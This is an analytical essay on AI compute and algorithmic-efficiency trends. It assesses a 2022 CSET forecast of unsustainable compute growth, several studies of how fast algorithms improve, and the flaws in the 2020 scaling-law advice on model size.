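Cheaper computing hardly changes these dates. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, the cost of the largest model still doubles every four months, and it passes US GDP in May 2027. Because the cost doubles so quickly, errors in the benchmarks also matter little. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's annual cost at 2.2 percent of GDP, while the figures Carey cites for NASA's peak year give about 0.55 percent. That fourfold difference moves the crossing date by only seven months.

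By July 2025, the line implied a training run of about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, costing roughly $2.6 trillion at 2021 prices. Grok 4 used about a thousandth of that compute and cost about a five-thousandth as much. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the whole industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, or about 3 percent of US GDP, which is less than half of what the line implied for one model.

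Lohn and Musser did not expect anyone to spend these sums, so they argued that the trend had to break within two or three years, if it had not already. They had evidence that it had broken. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, where the trend implied 20,000. Nvidia had estimated that a trillion-parameter model would take 42,000, and such a model would have been a year behind the trend if released in October 2021. Yet Lohn and Musser write in their introduction that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3.

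### Every data-centre chip for three years

For their second calculation, Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips a year went into data centres, and assumed that each lasted three years and performed 163 trillion operations per second. If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, by December 2025 training a single model would take all of those chips for three years. If their estimate of the supply was wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only a year.

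Lohn and Musser's estimate of total computing capacity was quite good. Three years' supply of the chips in their forecast would perform about 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. At the average speed of Grok 4's chips, about 560 trillion operations per second each, these would perform about 1.1 × 10^22. Lohn and Musser assumed chips that were too slow and probably too many of them, and the two errors largely cancelled out.

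The line was wrong about demand by a much larger factor. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours, though the estimate relies on rather vague statements from xAI. All the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could together have done that work in about 15 hours.

Lohn and Musser also worried about communication between chips. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, and each copy of Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter language model, had to be split across 280 GPUs. They said the resulting congestion was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could spread a transformer over many more chips. Megatron-Turing's training system had 4,480 GPUs, while xAI's Colossus had 200,000 AI chips by March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025).

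### The GPT-4 estimate

The CSET report's most accurate forecast used OpenAI's 2020 formula for the minimum compute needed to train a model of a given size, not the 3.4-month doubling trend. Lohn and Musser assumed that GPT-4 would have 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, and calculated that training it would require at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That would occupy 7,600 GPUs for a year and cost about $200 million.

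Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the earlier estimate was within a factor of two. Extrapolating the 3.4-month doubling trend to GPT-4's release date gives about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, 80 times too high. The earlier estimate's accuracy was partly luck, because its parameter count was a guess and later research showed that its formula balanced parameters and data incorrectly.

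The cost estimate was probably too high. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch's data and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has grown about tenfold since GPT-4. If Grok 4 is still the most expensive, GPT-4 cost roughly $50 million.

Lohn and Musser made the same calculation for a model with 100 trillion parameters. Training it would take 83,000 GPUs running for a year, or about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, and would cost more than $2 billion. They remarked that a nation-state could easily afford this and that it would use only 0.2 percent of a year's supply of chips. This is almost as much compute as was used for Grok 4, which a private company trained three and a half years later for about a quarter of the price. Their figures therefore implied that a model with more than a thousand times the compute of GPT-3 was feasible.

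### Why the conclusion did not follow

Lohn and Musser concluded that future progress would probably depend far more on efficient algorithms and hardware than on "massive increases in compute usage". Even if compute can't double every 3.4 months, it might still double every six. They expected growth to slow gradually rather than end abruptly, but they did not calculate the cost of slower exponential growth.

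The table applies the 2022 forecast's method to growth of 4.2-fold a year, the rate from GPT-3 to Grok 4. It starts from the forecast's figure of $1.65 million for GPT-3.

| One training run costs as much as | 3.4-month line, constant prices | 4.2× a year, constant prices | 4.2× a year, prices halving every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility ($3.5 billion) | 2022 | 2025 | 2027 |
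| The search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) | 2023 | 2026 | 2028 |
| A year of Apollo ($450 billion) | 2024 | 2029 | 2031 |
| US GDP | 2026 | 2032 | 2035 |

The slower trend is unsustainable too, but it can continue for years longer. Actual compute prices also fell faster than in the last column. Grok 4's compute cost about $85 per petaflop/s-day, while Lohn and Musser used $450, which assumed chips running constantly at full speed.

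Even after the slowdown, compute grew much faster than efficiency had by the CSET report's figures. The report noted that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold in six years, or only 1.7-fold a year. Grok 4 used about a thousand times as much compute as Gopher, one of the largest models of its day, which DeepMind announced a month before the report appeared.

Better methods have since replaced some compute, as Lohn and Musser expected. Epoch AI estimates that the training techniques behind reasoning models, which appeared around September 2024, let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. This helps explain how GPT-5 could use less compute than GPT-4.5. But these techniques appeared nearly three years after the forecast, and developers greatly increased compute in the meantime.

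Lohn and Musser based their policy advice on their expectation about efficiency. They recommended that the United States invest in AI education, issue more visas to AI researchers, and concentrate on talent instead of just outspending rivals on compute. They also wanted the planned National AI Research Resource, a government programme to support researchers, to teach skills as well as provide computing power. The end of the 3.4-month trend does not justify these recommendations, though there may be other good reasons for them. A government that gave compute less priority because of this advice would have done so just before compute increased a thousandfold.

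Their recommendation to give outside researchers access to the largest models has held up better, because it depended on a few organisations controlling most of the compute. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

### How companies paid

The cost of the largest training run grew about 2.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, using Lohn and Musser's more realistic estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3. Compute grew faster than cost because computing became cheaper. Even so, costs rose far faster than ordinary budgets do, so the growth required increasing investment.

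There was a reasonable argument for the forecast. In a later report, CSET pointed to sharply diminishing returns. Raising a model's computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased its pass rate on programming problems from about 65 to 75 percent, and a billion-dollar budget would raise it to only about 80. CSET also acknowledged that small improvements might be valuable enough to justify the cost. Customers seem to have found them valuable, as Epoch AI reports that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August.

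Companies also borrowed against future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of a $50 billion programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Investors have since provided or committed nearly $50 billion in debt. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys TPUs, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75 percent interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5 percent on the unprotected $4.5 billion.

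Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Carey's $20 billion ceiling looks low beside these sums, but they also cover experiments and serving customers, and most of the money does not go into any single training run.

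### The limits ahead

Chips are still scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion on capital investments that year and still not meet demand. By May, the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processors.

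Epoch AI's *AI chips* shows that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has still grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Training compute has grown faster, by four- to fivefold a year, so the leading developers can sustain that growth only by taking a larger share of the world's chips or using them for longer.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their share of the world's operating AI compute forever. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15 to 20 percent of it at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

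Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The longest training run* (2022) that a very long run achieves less than one that starts later with better chips and methods. If progress makes each dollar of training *g* times as effective every year, and a run must keep the chips and methods it started with, then a run of *L* years that ends on a fixed date achieves a result proportional to *L* × *g*^(−*L*). This is greatest when *L* = 1/ln *g*.

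A 2022 estimate put the limit on the length of a training run at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI now assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar 1.35-fold, for a combined gain (*g*) of about fourfold a year, which makes the best length 8.6 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would be less than six months. Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and would reach the limit around May 2027, though Epoch's range is August 2025 to September 2029. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

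Enough hardware already exists for a training run much larger than Grok 4's. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated the biggest site's monthly capacity. Twenty GPT-4-scale runs take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so a nine-month run there could reach nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If the largest runs have stopped growing since Grok 4, a lack of chips is unlikely to be the reason.

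Electricity may come to limit growth more than money does. Pilz and colleagues project that by June 2030 the leading AI supercomputer would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They think developers can probably get the chips and the money, but may have to spread training across several sites to get enough power.

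Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times, which would delay the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to 2035. The slowdown applies mainly to a company's total compute, and training runs could grow faster for a while if they took a larger share of it.

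## Did algorithms keep improving at the measured rate?

Almost every later estimate shows faster progress than Hernandez and Brown's 2020 finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. The later halving times are eight or nine months for both image and language models, and two or three months for recent models catching up with slightly older ones. However, none of these studies repeated the 2020 measurement on newer networks, and they held different things constant. Experiments since 2025 also suggest that the measured rate depends heavily on which old model researchers choose as the reference.

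### Retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as their fixed level of performance. They trained a copy of AlexNet, which included the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1 percent of the test images. They then trained later networks from scratch, mostly with publicly available code, and counted the operations each one used to reach the same accuracy.

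AlexNet took 90 epochs, or passes through the training images, at 0.77 billion multiply-adds per image. EfficientNet-b0, a network from 2019, took four epochs at 0.39 billion. Multiplying the two numbers for each network and comparing the totals gives the 44-fold saving.

Newer networks saved compute in different ways, as the record-holders show:

| Network | Year | Saving from fewer epochs | Saving per epoch | Total saving |
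|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

Each of GoogLeNet's epochs took more than twice as much compute as one of AlexNet's, but GoogLeNet needed so few epochs to match AlexNet's accuracy that it used less compute overall. ShuffleNet's gain came more from using less compute per epoch. Newer networks were not always more efficient. VGG-11 needed 38 percent more compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy, although it ended up more accurate. The 16-month figure therefore describes the best method available at each date and is weak evidence about the typical one.

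Some details of the method affect the result. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent after 62 epochs, and the other 28 added 0.3 points. If its creators had stopped at 62, the gain would have been 30-fold and the doubling time about 18 months. Hernandez and Brown also changed the schedule for shrinking the later networks' adjustments during training. Under the standard schedule, many networks matched AlexNet at exactly epoch 31, when the size of the adjustments dropped tenfold. A smoother schedule often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold, so keeping the standard one would have made the measured progress noticeably slower.

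The choice of accuracy target mattered less than the researchers had feared. When they repeated the comparison with the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, as the target, efficiency doubled every 17 months.

The choice of task made a much larger difference to the measured rate. Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, took an estimated 4 × 10^19 FLOP to train. In 2017 a Transformer matched it about a fifth of the way through a run of 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, so it needed 61 times less compute, which means efficiency doubled every six months. In Go, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with about an eighth of the compute roughly a year later. A single research group produced both programs, though, and Hernandez and Brown did not think progress over such a short period could be compared with that of a whole field. They left open how far the AlexNet rate would apply to other tasks.

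### Multiplying the two trends

Hernandez and Brown then combined their result with OpenAI's figure for training compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance fell 25-fold. They used ShuffleNet's 25-fold gain instead of EfficientNet's 44-fold gain because the compute trend ended in 2018. Multiplying the two figures gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective training compute.

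They called this the growth in effective compute, a quantity that some AI companies later wrote into their safety policies. It estimates how much more compute it would have taken to reach 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 methods with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Measured in doublings, about a fifth of the growth came from better algorithms and the rest from more compute.

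They presented this calculation as more speculative than the rest of the paper and thought that 25 was probably too low, mainly because the measurement starts with AlexNet and so leaves out any compute AlexNet saved compared with earlier methods. The first system to do something new may bring the largest saving. For example, scaling up DQN, an early DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo used. They suggested that new capabilities might represent a 100-fold gain that their method could not measure.

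"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" also gives smaller reasons why its estimate of progress may be too low. The later networks were hardly tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy, and the paper's copy of AlexNet started training from better initial values than the original. The estimate also leaves out savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from keeping chips busier. It could be too high for AI as a whole if image recognition was an unusually fast-moving field, but the paper gives this less weight.

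Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. The factor of 25 comes from networks trained with less than 5 × 10^17 FLOP, while the largest training runs of the period used several hundred thousand times as much. The 7.5 million figure is too low if new methods save a larger proportion in large runs, and too high if they save a smaller one. Nobody could settle this in 2020, and it became the main dispute about such estimates.

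### Faster rates in later studies

Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, measured progress in the same field without retraining any models. They collected the accuracy, training compute, amount of data and publication date of image classifiers tested on ImageNet, and fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from the other three. They counted any improvement associated with a later date, after allowing for compute and data, as algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with an uncertainty range of 4 to 25 months. The range includes the earlier estimate of 16 months, so the two results do not strictly conflict.

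Erdil and Besiroglu gave two reasons why the 2020 figure might understate the rate of algorithmic progress. AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target that even old networks can reach with a little more compute, so better methods appear to matter less. Retraining old networks also gives them the benefit of modern software that their creators did not have.

Their data only partly support the point about easy targets. The halving time is 7.7 months for a target of 60 percent accuracy on the first guess, which is close to AlexNet's level, and 5.4 months for 84 percent. It falls to 0.7 months only at 88 percent, about the limit of what networks could do at the time. This drop accounts for most of the tenfold variation they report. Even near AlexNet's level, their method gives progress twice as fast as the 2020 study, so the choice of target cannot explain most of the difference. Retraining is a more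 likely cause, along with differences in the networks each study included.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They assembled 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text, and started from a scaling law in which the loss *L* falls as parameters *N* and training tokens *D* increase:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

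Here *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to data. To represent better methods, they replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" amounts that grow with the publication year *Y* even if the model stays the same size:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Training compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate *a* + *b*. The fitted values imply that effective compute doubles every 8.4 months, with a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 16-month AlexNet figure is just outside that range. Other versions of the formula that fitted about equally well gave a median of 7.8 months and a range extending to 17.6 months.

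Whether efficiency doubles every 8 months or every 16 makes a large difference over a decade. Ho and colleagues calculated that better pre-training methods between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, whereas doubling every 16 months gives 108-fold over the same nine years. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, doubling every 16 months gives about 300-fold, and doubling every 8 months gives about 90,000-fold. Applying the 16-month AlexNet rate to language models would therefore have underestimated the gain by a factor of 200 or more. The translation result in the same 2020 paper would have been a better guide, although it rested on far less data.

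Ho and colleagues were wary of the 22,000 figure. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data, and they said their work was not compelling evidence that a very small modern model could match a much larger old one. They also could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data, because either would let a model reach the same loss with fewer resources. Even with these fast estimates of algorithmic progress, they attributed 60 to 95 percent of the improvement in performance to larger models and more data, and only 5 to 40 percent to algorithms.

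Parker Whitfill, an economist, raised a more basic objection in 2025. The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly untrue. If laboratories with better methods also tend to use more compute, or less, fitting the formula will attribute some of the benefit to the wrong cause. Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's first author, accepted the point in an essay for Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho wrote that the bias could run in either direction and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than the paper had estimated, and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the range for the 2024 estimate is now 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

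### Catching up with recent models

The fastest estimates measure something narrower, which is how quickly the compute needed to match a given level of capability falls once some model has reached it. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) examined this for models released between 2023 and 2025, including improvements in both pre-training and post-training. It measured capability by the score on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

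On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. On a weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, it falls 57-fold, which would mean halving every two months. The results for individual levels range from about 2-fold a year to almost 30,000-fold. The 30,000-fold line begins with Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later and, by outside estimates, used far less. Scher acknowledged that the field had not made that much progress in a week.

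The method is also prone to error because it always selects the model with the least estimated compute. If outsiders underestimate one model's compute by a factor of ten, that model is likely to determine the line.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments that the results depended on Grok 3 and one large Llama model. Scher repeated the analysis without them and found that the average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that claim. But Shah still thought the method overestimated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because reasoning models get part of their score from inference compute. Shah agreed, though, that threefold a year was too low for catching up. They disagreed more about what the number measured than about its size. For the following year, Scher expected a 20-fold fall and Shah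 about 13-fold.

A direct comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gives a similar result. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 40-fold a year.

Developers can catch up this fast because they learn from the leaders, often through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, without which DistilBERT could not exist. A 16-fold annual fall in the compute needed to match last year's best model matters for how quickly dangerous capabilities will spread, but it does not mean that the developer of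 the best model gets 16 times as much out of its compute each year.

| Study | What it measured | Period | Fall in compute needed, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching Seq2Seq in translation | 2014–2017 | 4× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, statistical fit | 2012–2022 | 2.5× (1.4× to 10×) |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, statistical fit | 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
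| Scher | Matching a benchmark score, median | 2023–2025 | 16× |
| Scher | Matching a benchmark score, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57× |

### What the multiplier means

Researchers call a multiplier of this kind a compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new method needs 2.5 × 10^19. The new method then has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If the old method needs 10^23 FLOP to reach a lower loss and the new one needs 10^22, the same two methods give a gain of 10 at that loss.

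The gain is the same at every scale only if both methods benefit equally from extra compute. The statistical studies assumed this in their main estimates. Ho and colleagues also tested some formulas that relaxed the assumption. These fitted the data nearly as well, so they could not tell from their data whether the assumption was true.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues took a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced individual components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. No single component made a large difference. The largest gain came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, which cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better procedure for adjusting the parameters cut it by a factor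 of 1.67, a newer way of representing word order cut it by a factor of 1.44, and changes to the learning schedule made almost no difference.

Together, these gains were smaller than their product, which researchers usually assume is the total. The separate results for four changes made since 2017 multiply to 3.55, but reversing all four at once made only a 1.33-fold difference. Old components seem to work better with each other than inside a modern network, so swapping them in one at a time exaggerates how bad they were.

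Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017 and reads text one token at a time. At the small scale of these tests, all the changes together improved efficiency 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for better data, better splitting of text into tokens, and designs that use only part of the network for each token brings the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times larger than that total.

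### Two changes that help more at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing gains by training Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. After subtracting the unavoidable loss, they found that the rest was proportional to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where *C* is training compute. Ten times more compute therefore removed about 19 percent of the Transformer's avoidable loss, but only 14 percent of the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 had almost the same exponent, so those improvements helped small and large models about equally.

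The team extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the total gain over the LSTM was 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 8.5 of these doublings, and the 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data, which also helps more in larger runs, accounts for another 1.9. Everything else contributes 1.4. The two largest changes make up 88 percent of the reconstructed gain, measured in doublings.

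This is a long extrapolation. The largest networks in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the runs used at least 10,000 times less compute than the models of 2023. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, even if the curves still matched the measured result at 10^16 FLOP. The conclusion that two changes dominate is more reliable than the total, because they supplied more than half of the doublings throughout that range. LSTMs might also scale better than the experiments suggest, since researchers have spent years tuning large Transformers but have hardly tried to tune large LSTMs.

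Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3,360-fold gain with the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 paper, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. But they treat the 22,000-fold gain as starting in 2012, and it starts in 2014. At a doubling every eight months, the gain since 2012 would be about 90,000-fold, and the unexplained factor would be closer to 30. Better data and the many improvements the experiments did not include could therefore explain more of the gain.

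Whether algorithms appear to improve at all can depend on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of model every year, a Transformer that uses only part of its network for each token, with steadily more compute. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency gain grows by about 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs get bigger. The gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold every year, so the rate of progress is zero. Both rates are correct, even though the developer has used the same algorithm throughout.

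This may help to reconcile the AlexNet rate with the faster ones. Hernandez and Brown kept the target at the 2012 level, which modern networks reach with very little compute, so their result misses any savings that appear only in large runs. Ho and colleagues studied language models that grew larger each year, and their fitted formula counted the extra savings from scale as progress over time. The experiments on small language models are consistent with this explanation, since they suggest a gain of only about 20-fold in a decade at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives for hardware. The explanation remains unproven, because progress in images and in text may also have run at different speeds.

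### What counts as an algorithm

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, Byrnes uses these experiments to argue that the eight-month figure is mostly an artefact. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM were ten times larger at 2025's scale than at 2018's, the statistical method would record tenfold progress over those years even if researchers had only added more chips. Excluding the Transformer and the 2022 correction, Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning method have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.

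Byrnes excludes several kinds of progress from that number. Techniques that let models handle long documents matter a great deal but are hard to express as a reduction in compute. Optimizing code for a particular chip can make a first attempt run many times faster, but the gains are limited because code can't use more than 100 percent of the chip's capacity. Post-training methods and tool use make models more useful without reducing the compute needed for pre-training.

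A narrow definition makes progress look slow, and the company figures that people quote may be based on a much wider one. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that the 2020 result was equivalent to about 1.68-fold a year and that the current rate was perhaps fourfold. Byrnes objects that fourfold a year over seven years would be 16,000-fold, though Amodei also suggested that progress had sped up, so the fourfold rate need not apply to all seven years. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60 to 40 percent, and its engineers bring it back to 60. If the company records that recovery as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same gain twice. This is a guess about Anthropic's accounting, and Byrnes admits to having no experience of training language models.

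As a check, Byrnes compares GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, with nanochat, a small language model that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better use of chips for 2.5, and better data for 8. Learning methods and data together would then have produced a 40-fold gain, which is a doubling every 16 months. This is the same as the AlexNet rate, which was also for a fixed, small-scale target. The division is a rough guess, so the match is suggestive at best.

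Better data is the largest item in that guess after learning methods and hardware. Some researchers, including Beren Millidge, whose argument Epoch AI describes, think it explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter heavily, choose the mixture of sources carefully, and use other models to generate training text suited to the tasks they want a model to perform. They also buy training data from companies such as Surge AI, which had revenue of more than $1 billion.

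There is little evidence on how much improvements in training data contribute. In one large comparison of training data cited by Gundlach and colleagues, most older web collections were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, but the team that ran the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the data in their own experiments. Loss on a standard text is also a poor measure of the benefit, because carefully chosen data may help a model solve problems without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia. Studies that use benchmarks should therefore find faster progress than studies that use loss, and they do, although tuning models for the benchmarks would also produce this difference.

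The difference between better learning methods and better data matters when extending the trend. An improved method usually spreads once someone publishes it and costs little to copy, but a company can keep its data private and may have to pay for new data each time it wants a model to learn a new kind of task.

### How fast are algorithms improving now?

In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all software improvements, including those in data and post-training, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and says the guess might change from one day to the next. The guess is well above the 2024 paper's estimate of 2.7-fold a year, which covered only pre-training.

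Comparing models trained with similar compute gives one reason for confidence that algorithmic progress is at least several-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year, based on the relation between compute and scores in other GPT models.

But Ho points out that at tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs don't differ enough to make that easy to believe. Ho thinks that better data and the growing advantage of some methods at large scale help to explain such a large gain, but is not sure that they fully account for it.

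Recent progress gives some support to the data explanation. If most gains came from methods that work better in larger training runs, progress should slow when training compute stops growing. But Ho observes that capabilities improved over the year before the essay with little growth in training compute. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP fits this pattern. Something other than larger training runs must have improved these models, whether data, post-training or new learning methods.

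The dispute affects forecasts about AI systems that do AI research. If such systems could improve algorithms quickly enough, progress might accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Researchers often judge whether this could happen by dividing the past growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If part of the past efficiency gain came only from larger training runs, this ratio is too high, because those gains would not continue with a fixed stock of chips. Partly for this reason, Ho now considers such an explosion less likely than before, though still possible.

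Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replies that the correction is probably small. It would be large if an LSTM were compared with models from a decade later, but companies can compare their latest methods with those of the year before. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company records a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, it can train a model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If matching that model with 2025 methods would have taken 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the corrected gain is 2.5-fold. Compute grew only threefold between the two measurements, which limited how much scale could inflate the result.

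This is a good reason not to apply the correction for a decade to one year's progress. But the size of the correction in the example is made up, and Davidson is guessing that companies measure their progress this way. An independent estimate that starts from older models would still need a larger correction. Davidson asks companies to publish both calculations. This would be easier for them than for outsiders, because it takes a series of training runs with last year's methods, and companies already use such runs to plan their next models.

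## Why was the 2020 advice on model size wrong?

Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. They based this advice on experiments with small models, where a few details of their set-up distorted the result. Unlike OpenAI's 2018 compute trend, the advice was already wrong when it came out. The large models of the next two years probably used 1.5 to 4 times as much compute as they needed.

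### The 2020 laws

Kaplan and colleagues found a separate power law for each input, which holds as long as the other inputs are plentiful. Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the training compute in petaflop/s-days:

- L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

A tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by about 16 percent, compared with 20 percent for tokens and 11 percent for compute. The compute law assumes the developer divides the budget in the best way, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times as much compute should build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as many tokens.

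This advice seems to contradict the exponents, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) observes, because extra data lowers the loss faster than extra parameters do. But the advice rested on another formula, which describes how the loss falls during training. In this formula, *S* is the number of times the training program has adjusted the parameters:

L = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

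Doubling the number of adjustments removes 41 percent of the second term, while doubling the parameters removes only 5 percent of the first. A fairly short run therefore gets most of the benefit of training, and after that only a larger model helps much. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data" and concluded that developers should train very large models and stop well before the models stopped improving.

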